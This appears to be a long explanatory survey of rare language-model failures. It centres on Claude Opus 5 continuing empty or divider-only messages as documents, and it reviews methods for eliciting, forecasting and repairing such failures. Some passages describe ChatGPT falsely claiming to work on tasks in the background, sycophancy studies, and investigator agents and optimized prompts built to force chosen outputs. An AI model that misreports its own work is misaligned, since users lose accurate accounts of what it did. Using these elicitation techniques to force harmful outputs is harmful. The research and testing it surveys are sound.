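Some harmless titles produced no readable reply. Anthropic's API returned a refusal in all 12 calls with "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". It returned none in 12 calls when the blogger removed the number, and none in 12 when the blogger changed "Cartographer" to "Blacksmith". Usage records for the refused calls showed that the model had written 45 to 70 tokens, which the service then withheld. The blogger could not explain why. Of all the calls to Anthropic's API, 10.7% ended in a refusal, nearly always when the message was an unfinished document. Some of the withheld replies may have been documents that were left out of the count.

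### The loop of "Done" and "Final"

The loop came from a run on Bedrock with thinking (the model's working notes) switched off. The visible reply still began with the tag that opens thinking, followed by working notes. In them, the model correctly concluded that the message was empty and that it should ask what the user wanted. It had written a suitable two-sentence reply by character 1,488.

The model then wrote at least six times that it was finished, but did not stop. Its notes shrank to one-word lines. "Done." appeared 27 times, "Final." 23 times and "Answer." 22 times, followed by "End.", "Output.", "Now.", "Ship." and "Emit." Of the 262 non-blank lines, 195 had fewer than 12 characters. At character 5,333 the model wrote that it was stuck in a loop. It then gave the reply it had drafted almost 4,000 characters earlier.

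A likely cause is that nothing in the visible reply marked where the notes should end and the answer begin. Each "Done." also made another one more likely, as in the loops that researchers have deliberately produced with repeated symbols. This doesn't explain how the model eventually got out of the loop.

### How a system prompt changed the replies

On Anthropic's API, the blogger sent `---` with different system prompts and counted how often the model wrote a document:

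| Setup | Documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", adaptive thinking | 1 of 12 |
| A one-line prompt saying that Claude is chatting with a user through a messaging interface | 0 of 24 |

Adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how much it thinks before replying, did not help without a system prompt, and the model still wrote documents in 10 of 12 calls. Combined with the short system prompt, it helped a lot, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. An earlier test on Bedrock, with only four calls per setting, had suggested that maximum thinking effort alone fixed the problem, with replies averaging 209 tokens instead of 2,794.

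The blogger thinks the model needs some sign that it is in a conversation. "You are a helpful assistant" gives the model a role but mentions no user or messages. Once the system prompt mentions both, the model can recognize an empty message and ask about it. The 24 calls without a document are strong evidence of a large effect, but they are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

The blogger was too optimistic in telling readers that ordinary chatbots were therefore safe. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its system prompt page, reproduces the main prompt for its chat website, claude.ai, dated 24 July. That prompt says that people reach Claude through a "chat interface", but Nicholls and several LessWrong users still got strange replies on the site. They mostly used "see the below", which may be a stronger cue than a bare divider because it indicates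 that more text is coming. The published prompt is also thousands of words long, so its mention of a chat may have less effect than it would in a one-line prompt. Nobody has compared the two messages under the same system prompt.

### "See the below" and its variants

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that people could steer the output by naming what was supposed to follow. "See the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one, and "see the story below" produced a story. This didn't work if the wording suggested an attached file, possibly because the system prompt on claude.ai warns Claude that a file the user mentions may not be there.

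Nicholls more often added the tag that opens the model's thinking, followed by a few words such as "Claude is a" or "The truth is". The replies then tended to resemble Claude's inner monologue, though they still varied widely. When Nicholls sent only the divider, the replies included mathematical fragments, a request to rewrite a story about a duck, and a rejection letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry* for a study Nicholls had never carried out. Some replies switched between languages or speakers, and one repeated "Please break the loop" several dozen times until Nicholls stopped it.

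Many of these texts used names and projects from Nicholls's life. Claude's memory feature adds notes from a user's earlier chats to the model's input, so the model had these details even though the message was almost empty. Nicholls's work concerns delusions involving AI, and the most common theme in the replies was a user losing touch with reality.

Results varied between users. One LessWrong commenter got strange replies about 70% of the time at low or medium thinking effort. Another failed more than 30 times on claude.ai with memory switched off, then succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Claude Fable. A third compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not produce the effect at all, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled their requests differently. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the prompt also seemed to work on Opus 4.8.

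### After 2 August

After 2 August, Nicholls could not reliably trigger the failure in Opus 5, though the prompt still worked more often on Opus 4.8. Some LessWrong users also found that the prompt had stopped working on claude.ai. Nicholls suspected that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but noted that the company had not commented publicly.

Anthropic's published prompts show no sign of a fix. The page has versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November but none from early August, and no version mentions the failure. If Anthropic changed something, it was probably the model or the software that prepares messages for it. Most reports of failed attempts concern claude.ai, and a change to the software behind that site would not necessarily protect developers who use the API.

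### Did the model continue the user's text?

The best-supported explanation is that the model continued the user's message as a base model would. This accounts for the replies that begin mid-word and the ones written as if by a user. It also fits the model's answers when people asked about a strange reply. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the model consistently attributed the text to the user, and Nicholls found the same.

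This explanation can also account for why identical calls produce different outputs. After `---`, a reply that begins "It looks like" and a document that begins with a heading may both be fairly likely. The model's opening is sampled at random, and the rest of the text follows from it. A system prompt that describes a chat makes the reply more likely. Without such a prompt, post-training probably does little to favor either opening, because so few users send a divider alone.

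But the texts differed from what a base model trained on ordinary writing would produce. The invented users wrote with Claude's verbal habits, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", and many of the texts were about Claude or AI safety. One LessWrong commenter thought the model was drawing on safety-related post-training. The original poster replied that people were more likely to share such texts than, for example, recipes. The commenter conceded that their prompt, "see the transcript below", might also have skewed the results.

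The model sometimes made the opposite mistake too, treating its own text as a message from someone else. In one of the blogger's tests, it wrote a message from an imaginary user who was learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and the message broke off at "Am I". The model then reasoned about the message as if someone had sent it, guessed how the sentence would have ended, and gave good advice about the dough. Markers that should have stayed hidden appeared in about 1% of the replies.

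### Was the chat template at fault?

A fault in the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the reply, could also make it unclear who is speaking. The blogger rejected this explanation because fixed text leaking from a template would be the same whatever the user typed, and the replies to `layout: post` clearly depended on the prompt.

That argument only rules out leaked template text. If a server left out the marker that ends the user's message, the model would receive unfinished text and continue it from the exact characters the user had typed. The normal replies to `hi`, `--` and cut-off prose are better evidence against this kind of fault, because a missing marker would probably have affected them too. The failure also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, although the two services could share the code that formats messages. A fault that occurs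 only with certain dividers remains possible, and outsiders can't inspect the template to check.

When Nicholls copied a strange exchange from the website into another window, the pasted text sometimes included a hidden notice that Claude had finished the response. Ordinary replies did not seem to include it. The notice could just be a label for screen readers, and by itself it is weak evidence of what the model received.

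### Were the replies other people's chats?

Some users believed they were seeing private messages from strangers. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* initially accepted this explanation but later abandoned it. Nicholls could not disprove it but considered it "vanishingly unlikely", because the supposed users wrote like Claude and many texts contained details from Nicholls's own life. The model had also been trained on many examples of user messages during post-training, so it could imitate one without copying it.

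The personal details prove only that those particular texts did not come from somebody else's account. The blogger's results are better evidence against a leak. The model wrote settings that fitted an unfinished header letter by letter, and stored chats would be unlikely to match it so exactly. It also put mapmakers in one new story after another, and a leak of random conversations should not keep returning to such an unusual subject. This evidence does not show that every text was invented, since a model can also reproduce passages it memorized in training.

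### Did post-training still hold?

The blogger and Nicholls disagree about how much of Claude's post-training survived. The blogger concluded that the model's safety training was still working and cited two replies. One was a 7,076-token dialogue arguing that removing a model's constraints would not liberate it. In the other, the model denied the blogger's claim that it was called Sydney and had a shadow self.

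Two replies are weak support for a general conclusion, and the second was to a message with clear content. Opus 5 usually answered such messages normally, so this test provides little evidence about what happens after an empty one.

Nicholls agrees that the model still knew what Claude was supposed to be like. In their experience, the model never complied with a harmful request when it was writing as Claude. But it wrote distressing scenes that Claude would not normally write unasked, including a monologue about destroying Anthropic that ended with the speaker disowning what they had said. Nicholls describes the model as "narratively set free" and found no stable hidden character, because the texts contradicted one another. One text described the model as conscious, and another, from the same prompt, described it as having "no interior".

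This evidence has its own weaknesses. Nicholls read several hundred replies but did not count how many were of each kind, and published the ones they found most interesting. The model's notes about Nicholls's research and the added thinking tag were also both likely to prompt dark monologues about AI.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if post-training taught the model several separate things. Claude's vocabulary, knowledge of its own character and some of its limits still shaped the text, but the model did not follow its more basic habit of treating a user's message as complete and replying to it. Measuring how much post-training contributed to the strange texts would require sending the same prompts to the base model behind Opus 5, which Anthropic has not released.

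## How are failures found without access to a model's weights?

Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model such as Claude Opus 5, but only people with its weights can read its embeddings or compute gradients. Outsiders have to work from the replies. Sampling is random, so a single reply is weak evidence about a prompt.

### How many tries are enough?

Suppose a prompt produces nonsense with probability $p$ on each try, regardless of what happened on earlier tries. The probability of $n$ normal replies in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 5%, which requires

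$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

tries, rounded up.

| Failure rate | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all $n$ replies are normal, the same formula shows that the true failure rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$, at the same level of confidence. That limit is 53% after four tries, 22% after 12 and about 12% after 24. Opus 5 wrote no documents in 24 calls under the one-line system prompt that mentioned a chat, so its true rate of writing them there could still be as high as about 12%.

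Chance can explain some of the disagreement over whether "see the below" worked. If a prompt produces nonsense 10% of the time and 100 people each try it five times, about 59 of them will never see it happen. Even at the 70% rate that one LessWrong commenter reported, three people in ten would get a normal reply on their first try, as Nicholls did.

But another commenter got more than 30 normal replies in a row on claude.ai. At a failure rate of 70%, the probability of even 30 in a row is about 1 in 5 quadrillion, so the two commenters must have had different failure rates, perhaps because of their settings. As for reports that the prompt stopped working in August, three or four normal replies are good evidence that the rate is no longer 70%, but it takes 59 in a row to show that it is below 5%.

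A host's sampling settings can also change the failure rate. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list of oddities on LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to break down when a user tells it that its answer is wrong. The list's author could reproduce this only when the software sampled from the whole vocabulary. Many hosts consider only the 64 most likely tokens, and from those keep only the top tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Users of these hosts will never see a strange reply that has to start with an excluded token.

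### Following up accidents

People came across both " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the Opus 5 divider by accident. A developer can search its users' conversations for such failures systematically. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, and look for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

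The reasoning models worked without a list of failures to look for, which makes the method suitable for finding unfamiliar ones. In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, then said it couldn't do the work. Sheahan's examples are mostly bad advice and false claims, not incoherent replies. Still, a user who sends three hyphens and receives a story about a mapmaker would probably react in a way that the method could detect. The method would miss failures in automated software, where there is no user to react.

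People without access to a model's weights mostly depend on what users post. Users share strange replies and ignore normal ones, so posts can show that a failure exists but not how often it happens. Anyone following up a post therefore has to start by sending the exact prompt many times.

### Changing one feature at a time

Once a prompt fails often enough to study, an investigator can change one feature and keep the rest fixed, as the blogger did with dividers. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the research organisation Transluce, Schwettmann describes preliminary work on automatically varying one feature at a time and measuring how each affects the reply.

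Detecting small effects requires many calls. If a change lowers the failure rate from 70% to 50%, an investigator needs roughly 90 calls for each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If 26 changes all have no effect and each gets a separate test at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 74% chance that at least one will look significant.

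A five-day project posted on LessWrong ran into both problems. Participants in a training course took seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations of each, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone, and tried them on 14 models. They sent each original prompt 20 times but each variation only four times.

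The participants expected more capable models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found no clear sign of either. In the sycophancy test, rewording a prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating it did, so wording had some effect. The pattern was weaker in the other two tests. One change, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, mainly in less capable models, though the participants acknowledged that they might be cherry-picking in singling it out. Comparing rewording with repetition is also useful when testing for nonsense, because otherwise a random difference between two replies can look like an effect of the wording.

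### Building a test from known failures

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined all three approaches by starting from mistakes that users had found by accident, varying the prompts and repeating each one. They collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions to test those skills. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. For each question they wrote variants with different names, clause order or visual details, and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. After removing ambiguous questions and ones that people found hard, they had 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

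They then asked 18 models each question six times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average success rate for these five fell to 86%.

This drop is smaller than independent errors would cause. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, only 61% of sets of 16 answers would be entirely correct. The actual figure is higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

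However, a model that failed one question usually answered the similar ones correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one question. Different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that question and 11 to the other three combined.

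These results show how much small details can matter, but the variants are not paraphrases, and some have different correct answers. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so most of the failures were not nonsense. The errors closest to answering a message nobody sent made up 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model either solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it had received or accepted a false premise.

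### Random fuzzing

Software testers find bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or randomly altered input and watching for crashes. Purely random input is inefficient for testing language models. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so a program that sends random three-character messages would send three hyphens only about once in 857,000 messages.

Failures are much easier to find when the test messages follow a pattern. For example, a program could send each of the 32 common punctuation marks repeated one to ten times. Trying each of these 320 messages three times would take 960 calls, which would probably have been enough to find the Opus 5 failure. But someone would first have to think of testing messages that contain only punctuation.

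In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the rate of outputs that random sampling almost never finds. They used small models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random string, such as English words in random order. For each kind, they tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token.

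To get the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random strings of each kind through each model. They selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion, then tried to estimate these rates with only 65,536 runs. At a rate of one in ten million, plain sampling with that budget has a 0.65% chance of finding even one example. (The true rates are themselves rough at the low end, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion strings.)

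Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws strings from a different distribution $q$ that makes the target token $t$ more common, then corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the original probability of string $x$, $M(x)$ is the model's top prediction, and the last factor is 1 if that prediction is $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of the strings drawn from $q$ produce $t$, and each of these is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$. The estimated rate under $p$ is then 1% divided by 1,000, or one in 100,000.

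Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose $q$, in one case with a search adapted from GCG. Another method fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to rarer cases. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than a simple bell-curve extrapolation. The bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the importance-sampling searches often found no string that produced the rarest tokens, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. It was more accurate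 than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

All the better methods need gradients or internal values, so someone who can only send prompts can use only plain sampling. These experiments also concern a single predicted token, which a program can check for, whereas a person or another model must judge whether a whole reply is nonsense.

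### Having another model propose prompts

A language model can write test prompts that are more varied than a hand-made list and more realistic than random strings. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of uncovering hidden behaviours in models, gives tools for this to an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A second model writes a diverse set of prompts, the software sends them to the model under study, and the agent receives all the prompts and replies. The agent can add a plain-language hint, so it could ask for prompts that contain no words.

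In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. One search method needed access to the model's internals, while the other only generated and tested a large number of prompts. They then sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred, which ranged from 1% of the time to nearly always.

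Chowdhury and colleagues were mainly looking for harmful or misleading replies, but they also found some harmless oddities. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The content was relevant, and they don't know why the language changed. The prompt used tags to separate the scenario from the task, so one obvious follow-up would be to remove the tags without changing the words.

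Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the replies using a list of yes-or-no questions. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploit gaps in such a list, so they revised it until the judge's verdicts consistently matched those of human reviewers. When failures are rare, even a good judge can raise mostly false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 is nonsense and the judge wrongly flags 1% of normal replies, about ten of every 11 flagged replies will be normal.

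Researchers can also train an investigator model specifically to find prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, did this in three stages:

1. They had the base model Llama-3.1 8B continue a million passages of web text, then trained an investigator to guess each passage from its continuation.
2. The investigator proposed several prompts for each target text. The researchers measured how probable each prompt made the target and trained the investigator to prefer the better ones.
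3. They repeated the second stage with a penalty for strategies the investigator had already found. Otherwise it tended to settle on asking the model to repeat the target.

The penalty led to more varied prompts. One prompt for the target "most inexhaustible source of magic" was the beginning of the J.K. Rowling quotation that contains it. The best prompts from the full method gave 4,096 test continuations an average log probability of −0.53, compared with −0.84 after the first stage alone (zero would mean certainty).

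In a second experiment, the targets were 3,600 wrong answers based on common misconceptions. Using the best of 25 prompts, the investigator got the chat version of Llama to support the wrong answer 85% of the time. The first stage alone achieved 82%, so the later stages added little. Some successes are debatable. In one, the prompt was a first-person account of a vampire bite, and Llama explained how the saliva alters DNA, which is a reasonable reply to fiction.

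The investigator doesn't need the target model's weights, but its training uses the probabilities the target assigns to particular texts, which a chat window doesn't show. Training is also harder when failures are rare. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 replies, almost every attempt gets no reward, so the investigator has little to learn from. Schwettmann says Transluce addresses this by sampling from a separate model to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, which provides a smoother reward.

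### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that testing misses can still be likely to occur when a model receives many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing nonsense, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a few hundred prompts.

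They first estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and then look at how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the relationship is close to a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

where $Q(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

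Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then fail with probability $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 with probability $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

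Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using outputs that the assistants should refuse to give. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of such an output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

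These tests relied on the exact probability of a chosen output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues also tried a version that an outsider could use. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many showed the behaviour. The average prediction error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The error may be small partly because 100 replies can't reveal rates far below 1%, which leaves a narrower range to predict. The experiment took at least a million replies, far more than most outsiders could afford.

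The method assumes that future prompts will be the same kinds as the test prompts. If a developer tested Opus 5 only on ordinary questions, the highest scores would indicate which of those questions were riskiest, but the forecast would not account for a message of three hyphens.

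## Does a failure need the exact prompt, or only one that means the same?

A developer who finds a prompt that makes a model produce nonsense needs to know which similar prompts will do the same. The request for a seahorse emoji fails in many wordings. Claude Opus 5, however, wrote unrequested documents after `##` and `---` but not after `<hr>`, which means the same as `---`. Trying a few rewordings by hand can suggest how far a failure extends, but a fair test has to vary the prompt in several ways and repeat every version.

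### Four ways to vary a prompt

An investigator can compare the failure rate of the original prompt with the average rate for four groups of variants:

- the same text cut into different tokens
- the text with a small edit, such as a missing character or an extra word
- prompts of the same form with a different meaning
- paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording

Suppose the prompt "Tell me about fortawesome." gets an unrelated reply 90% of the time. The investigator writes 20 variants of each kind and sends each variant ten times. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

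| Version | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tell me about fortawesome. | 90% |
| Different tokens | The same text, with "fort" and "awesome" as separate tokens | 15% |
| Small edits | Tell me about fortawesome | 70% |
| Same form, different meaning | Tell me about carpentry. | 1% |
| Paraphrases | What is fortawesome? | 85% |

These results would suggest that the token for "fortawesome" causes the failure. The failure mostly disappears when the word is split into several tokens, and it doesn't occur when another word takes its place in the same sentence. The paraphrases fail almost as often as the original, but only because they all contain "fortawesome". To find out whether the meaning also causes the failure, the investigator needs paraphrases that avoid the word, for instance by describing the thing it names.

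An average can hide large differences between kinds of edit. The 70% failure rate for small edits could come from 16 edits elsewhere in the sentence, which fail 85% of the time, and four edits to the word itself, which fail 10% of the time. The investigator learns more from these two rates than from the average.

If all 200 calls with small edits were independent, the margin of error on their average would be about 6 percentage points. But ten calls with one variant mostly give information about that variant, and allowing for this widens the margin to about 14 points. Adding variants would therefore narrow the margin more than adding calls per variant. Kelly and colleagues handled the same problem in their benchmark by resampling whole groups of related questions to compute their margins.

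People notice a prompt because it failed, so its first few results tend to overstate its failure rate. If 1,000 prompts each failed 10% of the time and someone tried each one three times, about one prompt would fail all three times by chance. The investigator should therefore measure the original prompt's failure rate again with new calls to the model.

The investigator should also choose the variants before seeing how models respond to them. Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that some model got wrong. That suits a benchmark meant to expose models' errors, but here it would make a failure look more widespread than it is.

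Finally, the change itself can cause failures, so the same changes should also be tested on some prompts that normally work. If cutting ordinary words into unusual pieces made 10% of ordinary prompts fail, a 15% failure rate for the re-cut "fortawesome" would not be unusual.

### The same text in different tokens

Tang and colleagues, who published a repair method called GlitchPatch in October 2026, give the example of "fortawesome". Asked about "fort awesome", with a space, the model described an icon library. Without the space, the string is a single faulty token, and the model described a game about building forts. Removing the space changes both the text and the tokens, so this comparison can't show which caused the failure. GlitchPatch keeps the text but encodes the same characters as different tokens. With GlitchPatch, the model described the icon library again, so the single token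 was the cause.

To break up the faulty tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rule that creates each one. This fixed 37% of the faulty tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, meaning the model could now repeat them, spell them and count their characters.

It also broke 9.7% of Llama's normal tokens and 6.5% of Qwen's. For example, "rastructure" is a faulty token in Qwen, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without it, "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces, and the model failed the tests on a word it had previously handled. Normal tokens greatly outnumber faulty ones, so the overall share of faulty tokens rose, from 17.2% to 18.9% of the vocabulary in Llama and from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen.

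Undoing more merges didn't reliably help. Going back two levels fixed 33% of Llama's faulty tokens and 44% of Qwen's, while going back three fixed 38% and 39%. GlitchPatch therefore looks for a separate split for each token:

1. It lists ways to build the token's text out of normal tokens, using at most eight more tokens than before.
2. It estimates how often each piece, and each pair of neighbouring pieces, fails in short tests, and keeps the eight most promising splits.
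3. It inserts these splits into full prompts. A split must pass three checks, and its score on 12 further prompts depends on how many failures it fixes and how many new ones it causes.
4. It tests the best split on four new prompts and keeps the original token if the split fails any of them.

When a user's message contains a faulty token, the software replaces it with the chosen pieces and leaves every other token unchanged. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85% of the faulty tokens, ranging from 81% to 91%. The design guarantees that no normal token breaks, because a normal token on its own never triggers a replacement.

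The 85% comes from picking the best available split, whereas a fair test would measure the average one. Splitting every faulty token by the same rule comes closer to that. On three models, with the same limit on length, undoing each token's last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them, and cutting them into single characters fixed 32% to 36%. Without the limit, single characters fixed 48% to 54%. So a typical alternative split still fails about half the time or more. One likely reason is that the pieces of a faulty token can be faulty themselves, as with the nested fragments of "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint".

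In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens are so short that no combination of normal tokens produces the same text.

Passing the three tests also doesn't mean that a token works well in practice. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about named things, copying tasks and code. The repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%, which left about a third of the answers wrong, perhaps because undertrained tokens often name things the model knows little about. But the models passed all three tasks for 29% of these tokens even before the repair, so many tokens that count as faulty do no harm in ordinary use.

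### How well models cope with unusual tokens

Breaking up a faulty token can only help if the model understands the pieces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this with ordinary text. They gave three chat models questions from 20 benchmarks, cutting the text either into random pieces smaller than the usual tokens or into single characters. Training had used only the standard tokenization. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, on average:

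| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Almost every token sequence in this experiment was out-of-distribution, yet most of the answers stayed correct, and accuracy on some tasks improved. The Llama tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 37% to 70%.

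Base models did far worse. When the question was split into single characters, they wrote barely readable text full of repetitions. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". The chat versions of the same models wrote fluent replies, and most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning.

The base models could recognize the words, though. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat oddly split words 91% of the time, about as often as the chat version (92%). Zheng and colleagues showed both versions a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The two versions scored 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both apparently treat unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. The base model continues the text in the same style, including the mistakes, while the chat model has learned to answer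 properly however the user writes.

To find out which part of fine-tuning teaches a model that the user's message is not its own text, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. They measured what share of the words in its replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. The share was 79% with normal fine-tuning. It fell to 7% when they ran the instruction and response together without markers between them, and to 18% when they kept the markers but replaced real exchanges with single responses cut in two at random. The model needed both the markers and real exchanges to learn the distinction.

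This is the same trained behaviour that failed in Opus 5 when the model continued the user's divider as if it were part of one document. Chat models usually keep this behaviour when a message contains strange tokens, as long as its purpose is clear. The divider was made of ordinary tokens but had no purpose.

The results for English don't carry over fully to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits lowered scores by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Llama's loss is about twice that in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the two studies used different tasks. Splitting the text into single characters lowered Llama's scores by 41%.

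Re-cutting did the most harm in languages whose words already break into many tokens. An investigator who re-cuts a prompt in German or Hindi should therefore expect more new failures from the re-cutting alone than in English. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters.

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial chat model with different tokens for the same text, because the services usually accept text and tokenize it themselves. To change the tokens, outsiders have to change the text too, for example by adding a space or changing a capital letter.

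### Small edits

Optimized prompts are very sensitive to edits. Cherepanova and Zou took prompts that had made Llama 2 or Vicuna write a chosen sentence and altered their tokens at random, repeating each kind of edit with five random seeds. Removing or replacing one of the 20 tokens stopped more than 70% of the prompts from working, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Rearranging tokens broke slightly fewer prompts, but rearranging at least four still broke over 95%. Removing the punctuation from the Llama 2 prompts broke 97% of them.

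In the paper's introduction, fewer than 20% of prompts survive the removal of a single token, but the results section supports only "fewer than 30%". The higher figure fits the result for two tokens, since 9% of prompts would survive two edits if each edit spared 30%. The two passages agree on punctuation.

A prompt counted as "defeated" if the model no longer wrote the target sentence word for word. The model may instead have written a nearly identical sentence, asked what the user meant, or produced some other nonsense. The figures therefore measure how precisely a prompt must be worded to force one particular reply. Nobody seems to have measured how often editing an optimized prompt makes the model respond sensibly again.

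Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, report results that seem at first to contradict the finding that optimized prompts are fragile. They used 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the base model Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular text. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. They then tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements at each remaining position. For 76% of the positions, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged.

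But harmless replacements were rare. On average, 303 of the 10,000 tokens (3%) left the continuation unchanged, and for half of the positions the number was 15 or fewer. So although a harmless replacement usually exists, one picked at random would nearly always have an effect, as it did in Cherepanova and Zou's experiment.

The last token of the prompt mattered most. Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never replace it, and it often formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. Pairs across this boundary were about as common in the training text as pairs of neighbouring words in ordinary writing, whereas most pairs inside the optimized prompts never occurred there. So a prompt that looks like noise can still end with a fairly normal cue for what comes next.

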